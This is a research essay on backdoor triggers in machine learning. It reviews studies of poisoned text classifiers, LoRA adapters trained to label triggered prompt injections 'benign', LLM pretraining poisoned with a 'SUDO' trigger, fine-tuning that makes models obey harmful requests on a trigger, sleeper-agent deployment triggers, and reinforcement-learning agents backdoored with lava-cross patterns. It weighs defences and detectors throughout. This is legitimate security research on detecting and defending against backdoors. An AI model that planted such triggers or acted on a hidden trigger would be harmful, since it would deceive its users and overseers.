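Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as memorisation of a part of a text, as opposed to memorisation of a whole training sample. They represent each text as a grammatical tree with the actual words attached. An element is any node of that tree, so it can be a word, a phrase, a clause or a structure, and they treat style as a combination of word choice and structure. The duplication frequency of an element e is

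Q(e) = N_e / N

where N_e is the number of training texts that contain e and N is the number of all training texts. If "tq" appears in 692 of 6,920 reviews, its duplication frequency is 10%.

Their definition of memorisation has a strength, β. A model has β-memorised an element if adding it to a text makes the model give the target label with probability at least β. This must hold for every text that lacks the element and that the model does not already assign to the target class. β is close to a guaranteed minimum attack success rate.

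They then prove a bound for a simplified case with two classes and a finite number d of possible models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new triggered texts < error on triggered training texts + √((ln d + ln(1/δ)) / (2 · N_e))

With a million possible models and a δ of 5%, the last term is 0.58 for 25 poisoned texts and 0.12 for 625. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, so the bound can't be used to estimate an actual ASR, but it does tighten as the element is repeated more often.

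Rarity matters because the proof assumes that every training text containing the element has the target label. The formula itself doesn't include rarity, so a common word that met this assumption would get the same bound as "tq". The assumption is easy to satisfy for "tq", but a common word also appears in clean texts with other labels, which would break it, just as clean red squares contradicted the poisoned ones in the earlier example. Repetition helps the model only if the repeated element consistently appears with the same label, and choosing a rare element is the easiest way to ensure that.

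In experiments on film reviews, the attack success rate stayed below 50% for both the rare word and the fixed sentence with 25 or fewer poisoned samples. The rare word reached 89.5% with about 59 samples (0.85% of the data) and 95.0% with about 69. Both triggers are almost absent from clean reviews, so these runs show how much repetition an outlier trigger needs, but not how repetition would affect a common one.

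Some triggers have no repeated element. *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) reports an ASR of nearly 100% with a learned combination of word substitutions that changes from one sentence to the next. Wang and colleagues say such triggers succeed only if the attacker also controls training, because a model trained normally cannot memorise something so abstract. They do not measure this, but if they are right, the lack of a repeated element is an obstacle to learning even when there are many poisoned samples.

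The theory leads to a defence called Bad Memorization Cleanser:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. List every word, sentence, structure and style that occurs in more than 0.5% of the training texts.
3. Add each one to texts that lack it, and flag it if at least 85% of them receive the same label.
4. Delete all training texts that contain a flagged element, and retrain.

The second step cut 15,104 different words in the film reviews to 368 candidates. The third step is necessary because words such as "the" appear constantly without deciding the label. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93.4% to 11.2% and clean accuracy fell by 0.85 points, averaged over four triggers and three datasets. The structure trigger on film reviews still had an ASR of 35.7%, but only about six points above the rate for a clean model.

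On the hateful and offensive posts, the defence also flagged three insults that no attacker had planted. They occur often in that dataset and nearly always with the label "offensive", so adding one to a harmless post usually changed the model's answer. A frequent word can therefore be a strong shortcut when its link to the label is consistent. The example is imperfect because the classifier is also supposed to notice insults.

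### One phrase with a rare word and one without

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared two trigger phrases on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a modern language model, using the same number of poisoned examples for each. Lelle trained the model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack a language model. The training used LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The poisoned examples, added to a training set of 546, were copies of injection prompts that began with the trigger and carried the label "benign".

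Lelle compares two triggers. The first, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites an internet standard and contains one rare token, "RFC". The second claims an administrator's authorisation, mostly in common English words. With 25 poisoned examples and a rank of 16, the reported mean success rate was 1.00 for the first trigger and 0.79 for the second.

The 1.00 is less certain than it seems, because only one seed was measured at 25 examples. The rest of the figure, which Lelle describes as a mean over three random seeds, is extrapolated from nearby example counts. With 24 examples, three seeds averaged 0.94. The 0.79 is an average of three runs, which gave 0.67, 0.82 and 0.90.

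The gap is also small when measured in poisoned examples. The first trigger had a mean of 0.79 with 21 examples, so the second was about four examples behind.

Several things other than rarity could explain a gap of that size. The second phrase is about twice as long. It also claims special authorisation, which makes the text look like a prompt injection when the attacker wants it labelled "benign". Lelle mentions length, common wording and meaning as possible causes but does not separate their effects.

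Lelle then tested which other phrases activated the backdoors. After 50 poisoned examples with the first trigger, other RFC citations activated the backdoor 96% of the time, or 90% without a section number. Citations of other standards in the same format did so only 17% of the time, and random rare phrases 3%. The model had learned to respond to "RFC", not to rare phrases or technical citations in general. Most of this broad response developed between 20 and 25 poisoned examples, as the success rate rose from 53% to 100% for the exact trigger and from 26% to 92% for other RFC citations.

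The second backdoor was narrower. In one of the three runs, replacing a verb in the phrase lowered its success rate only from 82% to 78%, but writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. Unrelated phrases almost never triggered the backdoor. Lelle concludes that the model learned a combination of several words because it had no rare word to rely on.

The second phrase weakens that explanation because it ended in an arbitrary code, "A7X", which is surely rarer than the words around it. Changing the code left the success rate at 78%, so the model relied little on it.

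Results from a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, cast more doubt on it. When trained with the first trigger, the model relied on the common word "per", even though a rare token was available. In two of three adapters, phrases that began with a lower-case "per" succeeded about 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. Even a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory" worked, because the model splits that word into pieces and the first piece is "per". The third adapter learned the trigger poorly, with a success rate of 30%.

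"Per" is common in English, but it may be rare as the first word of a prompt in this dataset. If hardly any of the 546 training prompts begin with it, it is also an outlier in that position, but Lelle does not report how many do. With only two trigger phrases and one task, the study is better evidence that it is hard to predict which part of a trigger a network comes to rely on than that rare tokens make triggers stronger.

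### Why 250 documents can be enough

If a model learns an outlier trigger without interference from clean data, adding clean data should not make the attack harder. The largest experiments on poisoned pretraining fit this prediction. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The main runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models saw more clean data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which the word "SUDO" in angle brackets preceded gibberish. Extra runs halved or doubled the clean data for the two smallest sizes. With three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

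At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training across sizes.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They continued pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model, on data in which a trigger made the text switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

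The trigger for these two behaviours was a phrase of three invented, Latin-sounding words that, like "SUDO" in angle brackets, almost never occurs in ordinary text. None of the triggers was in-distribution, so the near-constant count was found only for outlier triggers. This finding agrees with Manoj and Blum's result for triggers that clean data never contradict, but Seddik and Seddik's scaling law could also explain it.

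For an ordinary phrase, though, the density rule from the statistical theory predicts that the attacker would need more poison for larger datasets. Suppose a phrase occurs in one clean document per million, and documents average 1,000 tokens. The smallest model's 12 billion tokens would contain the phrase in 12 clean documents, and the largest model's 260 billion tokens in 260. With 250 poisoned documents, gibberish would follow the phrase 95% of the time in the smallest model's data, but only 49% of the time in the largest model's. A test with such a phrase could show whether the constant count depends on rarity.

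The effect of repetition in these experiments depended on how the poisoned samples were spread over training, as well as on their total number. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch (the group of examples processed in one training step), the Pythia model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If that is right, a model learns less from a hundred poisoned samples in one step than from the same hundred spread over many steps.

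These results also show a limit of Bad Memorization Cleanser. Its 0.5% threshold suits a few thousand film reviews, where 35 copies are enough to reach it. In the largest pretraining dataset, the poison's share of the tokens was about 3,000 times smaller than this threshold, so a filter based on frequency alone would miss it.

### Topics and events as triggers

A topic blends in better as a trigger than an unusual sentence structure does, because people can write about a topic in many ordinary ways. Wang and colleagues tested one such trigger on Alpaca 7B, a language model trained to follow instructions. The attack, which Yan and others designed in 2023, makes the model answer questions about Joe Biden negatively. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded in 44.5% of cases.

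At the same poisoning rate, the rare word on film reviews had an ASR of 95%. The two figures come from different models, tasks and measures of success, so the gap cannot be attributed to the trigger. Writing a whole negative answer is more complicated than giving one label, and a language model already has many associations with a well-known politician. A fair test would poison the same model with the same answers twice, using a topic as the trigger in one run and a meaningless word in the other.

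After the defence removed the flagged training texts, the attack's success rate fell to zero and the quality of the answers hardly changed (4.9 out of 10, compared with 5.0). An unpoisoned model therefore probably does not give such answers, so the 44.5% probably came from the poison. The repeated element here was a name. A trigger that depended on meaning, with no fixed wording, would give the defence less to count and, according to Wang and colleagues' theory, should also be harder to memorise.

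Some triggers depend on meaning in this way. Souly and colleagues mention work by Hubinger and others and by Price and others (both 2024) in which the trigger is a discussion of events after the model's deployment. Such texts need not contain an unusual word or any particular phrase, but their content is an outlier compared with the model's training data, even if each sentence reads normally.

### Letting a small model take the shortcut

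If triggers are shortcuts, a defender can try to have a smaller component learn them before the main model does, as the shallow branch does in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. The same idea applies to text classifiers. The defender trains a small model together with the main one and adds their scores, so the push that a training example gives to the main model's weights depends on the sum of the two margins. Suppose the main model is undecided about a poisoned review, with a margin of 0. On its own, it would receive a push of 0.5, but if the small model has already learned the trigger and has a margin of 5, the push is only 0.007. After training, the defender discards the small model, which ideally removes the backdoor.

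The defence depends on the small model learning the trigger well and the real task badly. A rare word is easy to learn because the model only has to detect one token, but sentence structure is harder. If the small model had a margin of only 0.5 on a review with the structure trigger, the push on the main model would be 0.38, and the main model would keep learning the backdoor.

Qi and colleagues' experiments suggest how well a small model can recognise structure. They froze each backdoored network and trained a classifier on top of it to tell rewritten sentences from normal ones. The classifier's accuracy was 78.4% for the LSTM and 96.6% for BERT, so the weaker network represented structure less clearly. Even so, the LSTM's ASR with the structure trigger on film reviews was 93.1%, and its clean accuracy was 76.7%. The structure was easier for it to learn than the sentiment, which is what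 a defender would want from the small model. However, 20% of the data was poisoned, and with less poison the small model might miss the structure while the main model still learned it.

A related approach is to restrict the main model so that it learns the task but not an extra rule. Wang and colleagues tested Moderate-fitting, a defence by Zhu and others (2022) that limits how closely a model fits its training data. On film reviews with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, it left an ASR of 11.1% for the rare word and 41.9% for sentence structure. If RoBERTa responds to rewritten reviews as a clean BERT does, about 30 points of the second figure would remain without any backdoor. The structure trigger still survived better than the rare word, although networks had learned it less completely. Here, as with blended images, how hard a trigger was to learn did not determine how hard it was to remove.

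Lelle's adapters show the effect of size more directly. With 25 poisoned examples, the RFC trigger succeeded 53% of the time in an adapter of rank 8, and at or near 100% of the time in adapters of rank 16 and 32. Clean accuracy was about 96% at all three ranks, so the smallest adapter had learned the task fully but the trigger only in part, even though the trigger contained a rare word. If this adapter had been the small model in a shortcut-absorbing defence, it would have absorbed much of the task and left part of the backdoor for the main model to learn.

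## Can reinforcement-learning agents learn triggers made of ordinary observations?

A reinforcement-learning agent, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a robot, learns from rewards instead of labels. At each step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts the network that chooses the actions to increase the total reward. The trigger for a backdoor is something the agent observes, and the attacker changes the rewards for what the agent does next so that it learns to behave differently when the trigger appears.

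*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors that force one action, such as a sharp turn, from those that replace the agent's goal, so that it drives to a hospital instead of a school. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes triggers that appear in a single step, such as a patch on the screen, from those that unfold over several steps, such as a series of moves by another player.

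An attacker can often build a trigger from observations the environment already produces, so reinforcement-learning agents are a good way to test whether a network can learn a trigger that blends in.

### A cross of lava

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, introduced in-distribution triggers for reinforcement-learning agents. They call a trigger in-distribution if the environment can produce observations that contain it, and "simple" otherwise. Unlike the graph experiments, this definition doesn't use an outlier detector, and even a pattern that appears once in a billion games counts as in-distribution.

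Their main example is a small grid world in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping into lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also contains a separate line of three lava squares. The positions of both can vary. The trigger is a cross or a T formed by the line and the river. Once the agent has seen this pattern, it is rewarded only for stepping into one of the pattern's lava squares.

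After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 with it. Ashcraft and Karra give no baseline from a clean agent, but such an agent has no reason to enter lava, so nearly all of those 94 cases must come from the altered rewards. This is clearer evidence of learning than some of the graph attacks provide, because their triggers also worked on networks that had never trained on them.

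Ashcraft and Karra also tested two simple triggers in the video game Boxing. One greyed out a corner of the screen, and the other distorted the numbers in the game's memory, which the agent read directly. The agents averaged a score of 52 in normal play, and −60 and −66 with the triggers. The agents trained for 25 and 21 million frames, compared with 40 million in the lava world, but the games, networks and measures of success all differed, so this does not show that the cross was harder to learn. A fair comparison would need an artificial trigger in the same lava world, with the same training.

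### What the attacker controlled

Ashcraft and Karra stress how easy these triggers were to implant, but their attacker has much more power than one who slips 100 photographs into a dataset. The attacker supplies the training environments, sets the rewards and decides how often the trigger appears. Ashcraft and Karra treat normal and triggered behaviour as two tasks that the agent learns side by side, and found that training often worked when 10% to 20% of the data contained the trigger. In Boxing, two of the ten parallel environments were triggered, which amounts to four or five million frames.

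Control of the rewards matters even more than the amount of poison. By the density rule, a common pattern makes a poor trigger because clean examples contradict it. In the lava world, the altered reward applies whenever the agent sees a cross, so nothing in training contradicts the trigger, however common crosses are. If an attacker could only add a few poisoned episodes to someone else's data, any crosses that arose by chance in the clean episodes would still be followed by the normal reward and would weaken the trigger. The experiment shows that an agent can recognise such a trigger and act on it, but it is a weak test of whether an agent can learn one from a small amount of poison.

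The same limitation applies to later work by a team that included Ashcraft. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the lava world in which lava squares fall at random and the trigger is a cross of five. Such a cross can arise by chance, but rarely does. The researchers could guarantee that it appeared and that the agent saw it, which let them implant the backdoor in a reasonable time. With only chance crosses, the agent would presumably have had too few examples.

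They also tried a more physical setting, where a wheeled robot drives to a target while other objects move at random. The trigger is a coordinated movement in which the objects flank or follow the robot, causing it to pursue an obstacle instead of the target. Reese and colleagues report that they implanted such backdoors, but they give no attack success rates in their account of these environments.

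Only one of Ashcraft and Karra's examples uses a trigger that is common in normal play. In it, four pursuer agents have to surround an evader, and the trigger for one of them is being one step away from completing the surround. Ashcraft and Karra retrained that pursuer for 1.2 million frames, rewarding it for almost surrounding the evader and penalising it for completing the surround, and it learned to stop just short.

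But a team that is about to succeed will usually pass through that position, so the pursuer cannot respond to the trigger and still do its original job. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues that triggered inputs must be a small subset of all inputs, because the normal task and the backdoor require different outputs for them. An attacker with full control of the rewards can teach an agent to respond to a common trigger, but the agent then loses its normal performance.

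### Ordinary parts in a rare combination

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) adds the condition that Ashcraft and Karra left out. It defines an in-distribution trigger as one that falls within the expected range of the environment but consists of conditions that are exceedingly rare in natural play and that an attacker can bring about on purpose. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis also describe triggers as outliers, because they should not occur without an attacker.

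Their first example comes from Breakout, a game in which the player knocks tiles out of a wall with a ball. The trigger is a missing tile, which is a common sight in the game, but the game's mechanics make this particular gap practically impossible. If the game can never produce it, the trigger is not in-distribution by Ashcraft and Karra's definition.

Vyas and colleagues tested the missing-tile trigger against a defence by Bharti and others (2022), which estimates the directions in which clean screens vary and removes everything else from what the agent sees. The defence removed a small white square in the corner of the screen but failed to neutralise the missing tile. This makes sense if tiles come and go during normal play, because the trigger then changes only pixels that also change in clean screens. In the statistical theory, a trigger could succeed by using a direction in which clean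 data do not vary, but the missing tile does not need one because it is unusual in how it combines with the rest of the wall.

A combination of ordinary features can be rare. If three independent features each occur in 10% of clean inputs, all three occur together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of them. A training set could have 9,900 clean inputs and 100 poisoned ones, with all three features in every poisoned input.

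| Inputs that contain | Clean | Poisoned | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular feature | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| Two particular features | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| All three features | 10 | 100 | 91% |

If the clean inputs all have other labels, a network that predicted the target class from one feature would misclassify the clean inputs containing it, but a network that required all three features would usually be right. A detector that checked the features one at a time would find each of them in at least one in ten inputs.

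The result depends on the features being independent. If they tend to appear together, so that 5% of clean inputs (about 495) have all three, the poisoned share falls to 17%. The result also depends on how many places the combination can appear in. If each square in the lava world had a 20% chance of being lava, a cross of five at a given spot would have a probability of about 0.03%. But an agent's 7 × 7 view has room for 25 different crosses, so up to 0.8% of views would contain one. With lava on 10% of squares, that figure falls to 0.025%.

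Triggers are therefore not necessarily harder to memorise when only their parts blend in. The lava cross is a counterexample to the claim that triggers within the normal range are hard to learn. Because the cross is meant to be rare, it does not test whether rare triggers are easier to learn than common ones. An experiment could test this by varying how often natural crosses appear while leaving their rewards unchanged and poisoning a fixed number of episodes, but none of these studies reports one.

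### Learning all the parts

A rare combination can still be hard to learn, because the network has to respond to the whole combination and ignore its parts when they appear alone. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes this problem for a language-model trigger that requires a text to start with the token "cf" and exceed a certain length. Length is the weaker signal, so the model may respond to "cf" alone. To prevent this, the training data include texts that meet only one condition, paired with normal answers.

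When a trigger is made of ordinary parts, like the bicycle and the umbrella in the image example, clean data already contain such near misses. In the calculation above, 99 clean inputs contain any given pair of features, and each one trains the network against responding to the pair alone.

Some layouts require the network to learn a more complicated rule than others. A lava cross is always five adjacent squares in the same shape, so a network can match it much as it matches an image patch. To recognise a flanking manoeuvre, the network must relate several moving objects. Reese and colleagues describe another environment that also requires memory. The walls of a maze have random colours, and the trigger is a particular colour pattern that the agent can no longer see when it reaches its goal.

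Memory is also a difficulty in *BACKDOORL* (2021), where two agents compete and the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent. The victim is trained to imitate an agent that had first been trained to lose quickly, which it did in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. When the victim loses sooner, it has less need to keep the trigger in memory. The victim reliably learned the backdoor after about 150 epochs.

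*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) comes closer to a direct comparison, though it studies software that forecasts how road users will move, not an agent. In preliminary tests, a composite trigger worked about as well as a purely behavioural one. With 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, the model did about as well on triggered examples as on ordinary ones. The result does not show how rare either trigger was in clean traffic.

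### Extreme values and typical ones

In a newer study of agents, Ma and colleagues compared several attacks on 11 tasks, but they copied only each attack's rule for changing rewards, not its triggers. Their results therefore compare reward rules and don't test in-distribution triggers. The attack they attribute to Ashcraft and Karra had an average attack success rate (ASR) of only 30%, compared with 58% for an older attack called TrojDRL and 85% for Ma and colleagues' own attack. The rule taken from Ashcraft and Karra reverses a negative reward when the agent takes the target action and otherwise leaves the reward alone, so it gives the agent little incentive in tasks where rewards are already positive.

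Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, varied the trigger itself. Their trigger replaces one number in the agent's observation, such as a speed or an angle, with a fixed value. They compared the highest and lowest values that occurred in clean play with typical values and with a value optimised by a search. The scores below are the harmonic mean of ASR and normal performance, with a maximum of 1.

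| Task | Highest value | Median value | Random value | Optimised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Pendulum | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The median beat the highest value by 20 to 29 points in every task, and the lowest value did about as badly as the highest. If extreme values made better shortcuts, they should have beaten the median.

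But there are other explanations. The extremes came from clean play, so they lie at the edge of the normal range, not outside it. A median value may be typical on its own but impossible alongside the other numbers, like a normal joint angle in a robot that is falling over. The combined score does not show whether the extreme triggers were hard to learn or disrupted the agent's normal task.

The low scores for random values are harder to explain by rarity, because most random values lie between the extremes. If Li and colleagues drew a new value each time, the agent had no constant pattern to learn, which would again make repetition matter more than extremity. Part of the optimised values' success may not depend on memorisation, because they came from a search for a value that made the agent favour the target action before any poisoning.

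These experiments support the idea that backdoors are shortcuts. When Li and colleagues poisoned a simulated robot called Hopper from the start of training, the attack success rate rose quickly while normal performance stayed near zero. Ma and colleagues also expect the backdoor to dominate early in training, since linking a trigger to one action is simpler than learning a whole task. Both groups therefore delay the poisoning. Ma and colleagues wait only briefly, while Li and colleagues wait until the agent's normal performance has levelled off. But the attacker can set the reward for the backdoor as high as necessary, which may partly explain why agents learn it so quickly.

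### Ordinary on the screen, unusual in the network

Vyas and colleagues also asked whether a trigger that looks ordinary on the screen looks ordinary inside the network. They trained a clean agent and a backdoored one in Ashcraft and Karra's lava world for 60 million frames each. Without the cross, both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes.

Their detector needs no examples of the trigger. It records the normal range of activity for 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes, such as the 2nd to 98th percentile, and flags an episode if too many neurons leave their range. The best version flagged 92% of episodes with the cross and 3% of those without it. The highest AUROC was 0.98, although the paper's introduction gives 0.96.

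The 92% probably overstates how well a defender would do, because Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges with 80 thresholds each and reported the best result. A defender without triggered episodes could not tell which setting was best. False alarms would also be a problem. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, a detector with these error rates would raise about 33 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

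The detector's success shows that a trigger made of ordinary squares can produce unusual activity, but it does not show that the backdoor causes that activity. A clean agent might also react unusually to a rare arrangement of lava. The backdoored agent then walks into the lava, so it may see views that are rare in successful episodes. Running the detector on the clean agent with the same crosses would help separate these causes, but Vyas and colleagues do not report doing this.

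*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for sequences of an opponent's actions that sharply reduce the agent's rewards, and counts any such sequence as a trigger. Because this method does not depend on rarity in either the observation or the network, it can find a trigger made entirely of ordinary moves. However, it also counts sequences that exploit a weakness the agent would have had without poisoning.
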